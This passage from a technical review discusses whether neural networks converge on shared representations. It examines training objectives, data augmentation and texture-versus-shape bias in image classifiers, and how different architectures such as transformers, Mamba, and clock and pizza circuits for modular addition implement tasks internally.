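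Their controlled comparisons gave more mixed results than that conclusion suggests. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different visual tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variance in these scores. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and a network that removed noise from images had the least widely shared. Among nine models trained on the same captioned images with three different objectives, the objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variance. This effect was not statistically significant, but nine models are too few to rule out an effect of that size. The score also measures something different from what Ciernik and colleagues measured. Two models can each share the same amount with the other 160 but share different things, so models could group by objective even if the objective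 had no effect on the score.

Objective and data are also hard to separate for a theoretical reason. Zhai (2025) argues in *Contextures* that a network learns its representation from the association between each input and a second variable, the "context". The context is a label for a supervised model and a caption for an image-text model. For many self-supervised models it is an altered copy of the image, so it depends partly on the choice of alterations (data augmentation). A classifier and a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet use the same photographs but pair them with different contexts, so much of what researchers call a difference of objective is a difference in context. Zhai also proves that several standard objectives can recover the same space of functions from the same context. In this theory, replacing labels with captions should matter more than replacing one loss with another.

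### The same order, different distances

Even when two objectives use exactly the same pairs, the resulting distances can differ. Shi and colleagues prove this for two contrastive learners, which tell genuine pairs of inputs from random ones. In their model, there is a true table of similarities K, in which every input has similarity 1 to itself. The genuine partner of an input x is x′ with probability proportional to

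P(x′) · exp(K(x, x′) / t),

where P(x′) is how common x′ is, and t is a temperature that controls how strongly similar inputs attract each other. Compared with chance, then, x and x′ occur together in proportion to exp(K(x, x′)/t), provided that the normalizing constant is the same for every x, as the theorem assumes.

One learner minimizes InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss. With enough data, its inner products recover the logarithm of this ratio, which is the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' idealized example. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the learner recovers K. The other learner minimizes the spectral contrastive loss, and its inner products recover the ratio itself. After its representations are scaled to length 1, their similarities are exp((K − 1)/t).

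For vectors of length 1, squared distance is D = 2 − 2K. Substituting this into both results gives

D_spectral = 2(1 − exp(−D_InfoNCE / 2t)).

The right-hand side always increases with D_InfoNCE, so both learners rank all distances in the same order. But its slope decreases as distances grow, so the spectral learner compresses large distances more than small ones.

Suppose t is 0.5, and the InfoNCE learner places a dog at squared distances of 0.2 from a wolf, 1 from a horse and 2 from a truck. The spectral learner's squared distances are then about 0.36, 1.26 and 1.73. The truck's squared distance from the dog is ten times the wolf's for the InfoNCE learner and less than five times the wolf's for the spectral learner, but the dog's nearest neighbors are the same for both.

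As both training sets grow, the two learners come to agree exactly on every input's nearest neighbors, so mKNN reaches 1, but CKA approaches a limit below 1. Two learners with the same objective come to agree on distances as well. A difference in objective can therefore lower CKA even when both networks have learned the same relation among the inputs. In this case, applying one fixed function to all the distances would remove the disagreement.

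The theorem also weakens Huh and colleagues' argument for a single endpoint. Their idealized example applies to objectives that recover the logarithm. A different contrastive objective leads to an endpoint with different distances, even with unlimited data and a world that meets every assumption. In this setting, the Aristotelian claim about neighbors still holds when the objective changes, but the stronger claim about distances does not.

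Shi and colleagues confirmed the predictions in the idealized model, but the order of distances matched exactly only with very large amounts of data. They tested whether all the distances among eight inputs had the same order in both learners of a pair. None of 96 pairs matched with up to 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), and 94 of 96 matched with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion).

Real networks behaved differently. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs failed even the test of agreement on neighbors. The best increasing curve removed a median of only 15% of the difference left after a straight-line fit between the two sets of distances. In pretrained vision and language models, a curve removed almost none of that difference.

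Ciernik and colleagues' results also suggest that, in the networks tested so far, the curve is not the main reason why models group by objective. They repeated their analysis with a version of RSA that uses only the ranks of distances, which no increasing curve can change. The scores for models with different objectives still varied from pair to pair and closely followed CKA, whereas they would all have been 1 if objectives differed only by such a curve.

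### Inside and outside the training data

The choice among broad training sets seems to matter little. Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different web-scale training sets. How widely a model's dimensions were shared varied little among them, and less than among seven models picked at random. A narrower training set can make a difference. In a separate group of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on diverse objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

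However, narrower training data can also make the similarities between models more consistent. Ciernik and colleagues trained four architectures once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the scene-trained models were more consistent across datasets. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a specialized domain leaves fewer possible solutions than the more varied ImageNet. This result fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' argument that training on more tasks narrows the range of representations. But the test had only six pairs of models for each training set, and it concerned how consistent the similarities were across datasets, not how strong they were.

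Models of molecules and materials give more direct evidence about data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take in atomic coordinates, protein sequences, ordinary language or text encodings of molecules. It mainly measured similarity with Huh and colleagues' neighbor-restricted version of CKA. Many of the models were interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. On materials like those in their training data, the potentials that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best-performing model, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts.

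The weaker models resembled neither the best one nor each other. Edamadaka and colleagues describe them as settled in separate local optima, with nearly unrelated information in their representations. Training data mattered more than architecture. For example, models with the eSEN architecture trained on the materials dataset OMat24 were closer to models with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on another materials dataset. The target energies in the two datasets were calculated with different settings, so the labels changed along with the materials.

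The model MACE-OFF was accurate on small molecules but only weakly similar to the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret it as having reached another local optimum. They have some independent support for this, since Orb V3, a model from the main group, did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemical benchmark. Without such support, the same interpretation could be used to explain away any accurate model that didn't fit the convergence claim.

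The degree of agreement also depends on what researchers compare. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each model's representation over all the atoms in a structure and found that some Orb V3 models aligned strongly with MACE models. Shi and colleagues contrast this result with a 2026 study by Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh, who compared representations of single atoms in crystals. Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between an atom's nearest neighbors in Orb V3's representation space and its nearest neighbors in those of other models, including MACE. The two studies used different materials and measures, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

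The pattern changed when Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on OMol25, whose molecules are larger and more complex than those most of the models had trained on. Almost all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. They now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations had collapsed into forms that the architecture imposes and that lack important chemical detail.

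The models' near neighbors matched less well on these molecules than on familiar materials, but measures of overall geometry gave higher similarity, even though the models performed worse on the molecules. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that models have converged on an accurate representation of the world unless they also predict well on the same inputs.

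## Does data augmentation decide whether an image classifier follows texture or shape?

Engineers usually crop, flip, recolor or blur photographs at random during training, mainly so that an image classifier generalizes better to new images. This data augmentation doesn't change the architecture, the labels or the underlying photographs, but it can change which properties of an image the classifier uses. The best-studied case is whether the classifier relies on an object's surface texture or its shape.

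### The cue-conflict test

In ordinary photographs, texture and shape usually match, since things with a cat's outline usually have cat fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two conflict. For example, they filled a cat's outline with elephant skin using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The full test has 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories, but researchers leave out the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category.

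A classifier's answer can match the shape, the texture or neither, and the score ignores the last group:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

Suppose a classifier labels 117 of 1,000 conflict images by shape, 484 by texture and 399 as some other category. Its shape bias is 117/601, or 19.5%. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how well the network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 80% score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because the network has become worse at recognizing textures.

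In the original results, a standard ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%. Its shape bias over the whole test was 22.1%, and three other ImageNet classifiers scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Ten people who saw each image for a fifth of a second scored 95.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a stylized version of ImageNet, in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Local texture no longer predicted the class, and shape bias rose to 81%. The network trained on these images still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. The standard network did so for only 16.4% of stylized images.

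BagNets are networks that can use only small patches of an image, not the arrangement of those patches. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylized version. So a classifier can do fairly well on ImageNet from local detail alone. An architecture that relies on texture after standard ImageNet training can also learn to use shape if its training images make texture useless. But repainting a million photographs is an extreme intervention, and these results don't show whether ordinary training choices have a similar effect.

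### Cropping, color, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) took up that question in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first checked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, which suggested that the texture bias came from training on ImageNet.

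Hermann and colleagues mainly suspected random cropping of making classifiers favor texture. The standard method cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to a fixed size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and none of the outline. The researchers trained four architectures with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the center of each image.

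| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, center crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Center crops raised shape bias in all four networks, but they cost between 3 and 9 percentage points of accuracy.

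Next they tried augmentations that change an image's appearance. They trained a ResNet-50 with random crops and applied each augmentation to about half of the training examples. Color distortion raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and random pixel noise to 30.7%. Rotating the images by quarter turns or blanking out squares made little difference. They then combined the effective augmentations. Each row of the next table adds one change to those above it. The "shape answers" and "texture answers" columns give the share of all conflict images that the network assigned to the shape or texture category.

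| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmentations applied to 75% of examples | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
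| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive. This is nearly true of color distortion and blur, which raise shape bias by 6.3 and 5.7 points separately and 11.2 together. It is less true of noise, which adds 11.2 points alone but only 5.4 on top of the other two. The share of shape answers more than tripled while the share of texture answers fell by half, so the rise in shape bias reflects more shape answers as well as fewer texture answers.

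The first three additions nearly double shape bias and lower accuracy by less than one point. Raising shape bias above 50% lowers accuracy by several more points. But the same changes improve accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, from 22.4% to 30.5% in the last row. Huh and colleagues judge capability by the number of tasks a network solves, and by that standard it is not obvious which of these networks is more capable.

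### Objective, architecture and hidden shape information

Hermann and colleagues also compared training objectives. They froze each network's convolutional layers, trained a new classifier on top, and ran the cue-conflict test. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels had a shape bias of 21.9%, while one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 37.0%. The difference in augmentation is enough to explain this gap. SimCLR learns to match altered copies of an image, and the alterations include color distortion and blur. A supervised network trained with the same augmentations had a shape bias of 40.4%.

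That control matters for Ciernik and colleagues' finding that models group by objective. Self-supervised methods often come with their own augmentations, so if a comparison doesn't match augmentations across models, differences that seem to come from the objective may come from the augmentations.

Still, the training objective had some effect of its own. Networks trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a higher shape bias than supervised ones, in both AlexNet (47.0% against 29.8%) and ResNet-50 (32.3% against 21.9%). A texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with that task. Another self-supervised objective lowered ResNet-50's shape bias to 14.4%.

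Architecture had a limited effect on shape bias. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, and as a group they were no more shape-biased than the other networks.

These scores all describe a network's final answers, but its internal representations may contain information that doesn't affect those answers. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the shape or texture category of conflict images from the layers of texture-biased networks. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they recovered shape for 77.9% of images and texture for 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. At the corresponding point in ResNet-50, they recovered shape for 66.2% and texture for 80.9%. Shape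 was harder to recover from later layers, so these networks encode shape but discard some of it in their last stages.

Hermann and colleagues also classified each conflict image by its five nearest neighbors in the representation. In the penultimate layer of a supervised ResNet-50, this assigned 60.5% of images to their texture category and 4.3% to their shape category. For a ResNet-50 trained with BigBiGAN, a method that learns by generating images, it assigned 34.9% to texture and 15.9% to shape. The two networks therefore differ in which images they place close together, which is what mKNN measures.

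### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test may exaggerate the contrast between networks and people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) list several problems with it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer copies color and bits of local shape along with texture, and it covers the background as well as the object, so cues for the texture category fill more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

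People may also have followed shape because they couldn't make out the textures. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues and found that participants told to go by texture named the right category only 14.2% of the time.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people took a corresponding test, this time choosing from written category names.

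| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

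The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape more than texture, which weakens their comparison between the two cues. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied on both cues equally would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Their experiment also measures something different from the cue-conflict experiment, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still cope well when texture is merely faint. And some of what they call local shape, such as the curve of an ear or the edge of a wheel, could count as texture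 in the cue-conflict images. Both sets of results fit a network that depends heavily on local detail and fairly little on the overall outline.

Comparisons between networks under the same disruption are safer, and on these Burgert and colleagues agree with Hermann and colleagues. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture and similar accuracy on intact images (95.4% and 93.1%), but they keep 28% and 62% of that accuracy when local shape is disrupted. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation and regularization with longer training, so the gap can't be attributed to augmentation alone. Some modern augmentations also resemble the shuffling test, which may have given that network an advantage.

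The training images matter as well. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, using random crops and horizontal flips for all of them. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, the medical ones were more sensitive to the loss of color, and the satellite ones depended most on texture. Augmentation therefore selects among the cues that the dataset makes useful.

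Kim and colleagues also found mixed results with a newer test. They prepared separate images of clear shapes and clear textures, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct category among all its categories. On this test a baseline ResNet-50 had essentially no texture bias, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But across 32 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different strategies, augmentations that distort texture or mix images increased the preference for shape. This is weaker support for the influence of training than it seems, because Kim and colleagues had predicted these effects and used the match as evidence that their test works. Training choices influence the results on all three tests, but whether a standard network counts as texture-biased depends on the test.

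### Larger and newer models

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) each set records for human-like behavior on tests that included shape bias, so captions and scale at first seemed to close the gap with people. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them.) Later measurements found a large gap in vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues measured shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when these models had to pick one of the 16 categories. Most scored above the roughly 60% of the CLIP image network that many of them contain, but all scored well below people.

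Rewording the prompt could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% with little effect on accuracy. The weights stayed the same, so the image representation must contain both texture and shape information, and the prompt affects which one determines the answer.

Blurring or shrinking the images given to a trained model can also raise its shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a large CLIP-style model whose shape bias was 60% on unaltered images. The bias rose steadily with the strength of the blur, and blurring also raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. The paper offers a similar explanation for the 99% shape bias of Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted for classification. Imagen shrinks its inputs to 64 by 64 pixels, which erases fine texture.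 This is a simpler explanation than the one some had drawn from Imagen's score, that learning to generate images produces human-like vision. A high shape bias may therefore reflect the resolution of the input more than anything the network has learned.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to supervised training shifted image networks markedly toward shape on a cue-conflict set of small images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that the balance between shape and texture varies strongly from one object category to another, so an average can hide large differences between categories.

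A model can also score high on the cue-conflict test without recognizing overall shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it recognizes both, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Training on stylized images raised shape bias a great deal but hardly improved this score. A vision transformer trained on labels solved 23.6% of the pairs, while one of the same size trained on captioned images solved 77.8%, though their ImageNet accuracies were similar (76.4% and 75.0%). The two models differed in both training objective and data.

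*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) found that leading models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families did much worse than people at matching identical shapes that differed in orientation, color or texture. Newer generations have since replaced the models it tested.

### Several solutions to one dataset

Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased networks had lower ImageNet accuracy, so someone who believes that good models converge could dismiss them as worse classifiers. That objection fails for the networks in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). Lu, Thorat and colleagues changed the preprocessing during training to imitate the development of human sight. The images started out blurry, with weak contrast and little color, and gradually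 became sharp and colorful.

The experiments used ResNet-50s trained on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%, while one version of the schedule gave 70% and 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 90%, within the human range, though versions that favored shape more strongly were generally somewhat less accurate. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures. Most of the increase came from contrast. In separate runs, the contrast schedule alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while the blur schedule alone gave 41%. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to the random seed.

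Networks with the same architecture, photographs, labels and objective can reach similar accuracy by relying on different cues. This is a problem for Huh and colleagues' argument that each task and training example rules out some representations. A million labeled photographs rule out many, but they leave at least two workable sets of features, and the preprocessing determines which set a network learns. More varied tasks might narrow the choice. For instance, a network that needs texture would do poorly at recognizing sketches. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate ResNet-50s made better use of both shape and texture, as one would expect if better models were converging on a representation that includes both.

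Two networks could weight the same cues differently and therefore disagree about which images are neighbors. Standard comparisons may miss this because, in ordinary photographs, an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur. A network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape can therefore place the same cats close together and get a high mKNN. The disagreement appears on images where shape and texture conflict. Shared preprocessing can also hide it, because models trained with the same cropping recipe may resemble one another partly for that reason, regardless of what the photographs capture about the world.

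## Do different architectures solve the same task by different internal methods?

Changing a network's architecture changes the operations it can use, but evidence from large models is mixed on whether this alters representations more than a new seed or cropping recipe does. The image models that Ciernik and colleagues compared grouped by training objective more than by architecture, and convolutional networks with different designs make many of the same mistakes. However, similarity scores and errors don't show how a network reaches its answer. Researchers have come closest to identifying whole algorithms in small networks trained on simple tasks.

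### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighboring parts of an image, whereas a vision transformer can compare distant patches from the first layer on. By 2021, transformers had matched convolutional networks at classifying images. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) examined whether the two had learned the same representations, using CKA to compare the layers of ResNets with those of vision transformers, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection.

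The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the transformer was unlike any part of the ResNet. The transformers were also more uniform, with similar representations in their lower and upper layers, while the ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages.

Attention explains part of this. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and in the first block some attended mainly to nearby patches and others to patches across the whole image. Raghu and colleagues compared subsets of these heads with the early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the subsets became more global. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, explain much of the uniformity across layers. Without them in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it.

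Other differences have more to do with how the two architectures produce an answer than with how they process the image. Raghu and colleagues suspect that the transformer's last third differs from the ResNet's layers because it mainly updates the class token, an extra position that the network uses to produce its answer. ResNets average over all positions instead. When the researchers trained transformers to average too, the final representation at each position was less closely tied to its own patch of the image, as in a ResNet.

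Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they performed much worse than those trained on more data. With more data, they learned some of the local processing that is built into convolution. This is some evidence for convergence, but only in the early layers.

*Norm or Direction?* (2026) used CKA to compare VMamba, an image network built around a state-space component, with MambaOut, a similar design without that component. It also found more agreement in the earlier stages, where the two networks' representations were highly similar. Further training on segmentation, the task of outlining objects, changed VMamba's final stage substantially but changed MambaOut's little.

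### Transformers and state-space models

Among language models, the main contrast is between transformers and state-space models such as Mamba. A transformer can access every earlier token, while a state-space model processes tokens in order and compresses them into a state of fixed size. If architecture determined method, the two should solve the same task differently.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 24,576 features from each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with its own over a million tokens.

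| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's training run | 0.81 |
| The model's random seed as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture as well | 0.74 |

By this measure, models with different architectures differ only a little more than models with the same architecture and different seeds. The comparison slightly favors Mamba because it has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many candidate matches. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while features for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

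Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, likewise found no systematic divergence between Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M. Overlap was toward the upper end of the observed range for 99.98% of Mamba's features. A measure that puts nearly every feature at one end of its range can hardly distinguish good matches from mediocre ones, so Wang and colleagues' graded comparison is more informative.

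Similar features can still take part in different computations. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on associative recall. The model receives pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by a query such as "C", and must output "3". Transformers are thought to do this by induction, in which the first layer copies information about each key (such as C) to the position of its value (3), and the second layer finds the position with the key that matches the query.

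To test this, Arora and colleagues replaced the key with a wrong one, which made the models answer incorrectly. They then restored the original activations at a single position between the two layers. If restoring the value's position brings back the correct answer, the first layer must already have stored the key there. If restoring the query's position brings it back, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer for the largest models.

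| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based, a hybrid with a simpler form of attention, use two-layer induction. Mamba and DeltaNet finish the retrieval in one layer.

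Further tests made this contrast less sharp. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba links keys to values with a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Mamba therefore also performs a kind of induction, but within a single layer. Without the convolution, it failed at associative recall. On a second retrieval task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without the convolution learned the transformer's two-layer method instead. The state-space design thus permits both methods, and which one Mamba learns depends partly on whether a shortcut such as the convolution is available. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the pretrained Mamba's induction circuit resembled Pythia's, except that Mamba often used the convolution to store a token's information one position later.

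### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the task where researchers have come closest to reading a whole algorithm from a network's weights. The network receives two numbers a and b, both less than some p, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 59. In many of them, the learned input vectors lay on circles. On each circle, the number t sits at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The networks appeared to use these circles in two ways.

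The "clock" method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. Take p = 12 and k = 1, so that 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The network multiplies coordinates according to the rules

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

which gives (0.87, 0.5). That point lies at 30°, the position of 1.

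The "pizza" method averages the two vectors instead. The average of the same two points is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The average for 6 and 7, which also sum to 1, lies at 195°, on the same line through the center but on the opposite side. The averages of all pairs with the same sum fall on a single line like this, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which doubles the angle and has the same value at both ends of the line.

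The clock method requires multiplying inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies one input by weights computed from another. The pizza method requires only sums and absolute values, which ordinary layers with ReLU units (units that set negative values to zero) can easily compute.

They also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

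The clock's score for the right answer is always 1, while the pizza's depends on how far apart the inputs are. For example, the pizza's score is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the average falls at the center and the score is 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

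Zhong and colleagues based their main test on this dependence. Distance irrelevance is

q = (average spread of correct scores among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread over all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. An ideal pizza has q = 0, because a − b alone determines its correct score. A transformer with constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, had q = 0.17, while a standard transformer had q = 0.85. A second test measures whether a small change to either input vector affects the scores in the same way. It should in a pizza, where the inputs enter only through their sum. The cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the standard one.

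### Moving from one method to the other

To find out what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

Here M is the learned attention pattern, J is a constant pattern, and α is the attention rate. At a width of 128 (the length of the network's internal vectors), networks with low α scored as pizzas and those with high α as clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed a higher α to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention.

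This trend suggested that a wide enough network would learn the pizza method even with full attention. After several tries, training transformers of width 1,024 with full attention (α = 1) produced one that did, with q = 0.156. Architecture therefore makes one method more likely without ruling out the other. All the networks in the comparison answered every validation example correctly, so accuracy does not distinguish the two methods.

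The clear contrast applies to only a minority of the networks. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 34% of the one-layer transformers had input vectors that met the strict standard for circles, and at most 12% of deeper ones did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the study left their methods largely unexplained.

### Many solutions within one family

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader class of tasks by training transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers) to combine elements of seven mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

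One proposal is that the networks assign a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network would compute ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), then score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is greatest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice that of the clock algorithm.

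A group usually has several basic families of such matrices, and a network can use any workable combination. The group of 120 rearrangements has six families apart from a trivial one. Over 50 seeds, an MLP most often learned two families, one one-dimensional and the other four-dimensional. Some runs learned other families or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional family. Transformers consistently learned fewer families than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

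Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds in a weak form, in which all networks use the same kinds of circuit, but not in a strong form, in which they learn the same circuits. The networks learned a second four-dimensional family less often than the first, even though the second performs better for a given total size of weights. Huh and colleagues argue that a bias toward simplicity narrows the possibilities. Their argument requires a measure of simplicity that predicts which families networks learn more often, and the number of dimensions predicts this only loosely.

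Researchers dispute even the shared algorithm. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and described a different method, in which the networks sort the rearrangements into cosets, which are subsets such as "all rearrangements that put the first object in third place".

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and MLPs are all versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only 10 is in both.

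A neuron that follows a wave can supply this kind of partial information. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so it takes the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. When the modulus is 67, which is prime, the value changes slightly, from 1 at 0 to 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the network adds up the evidence from several frequencies.

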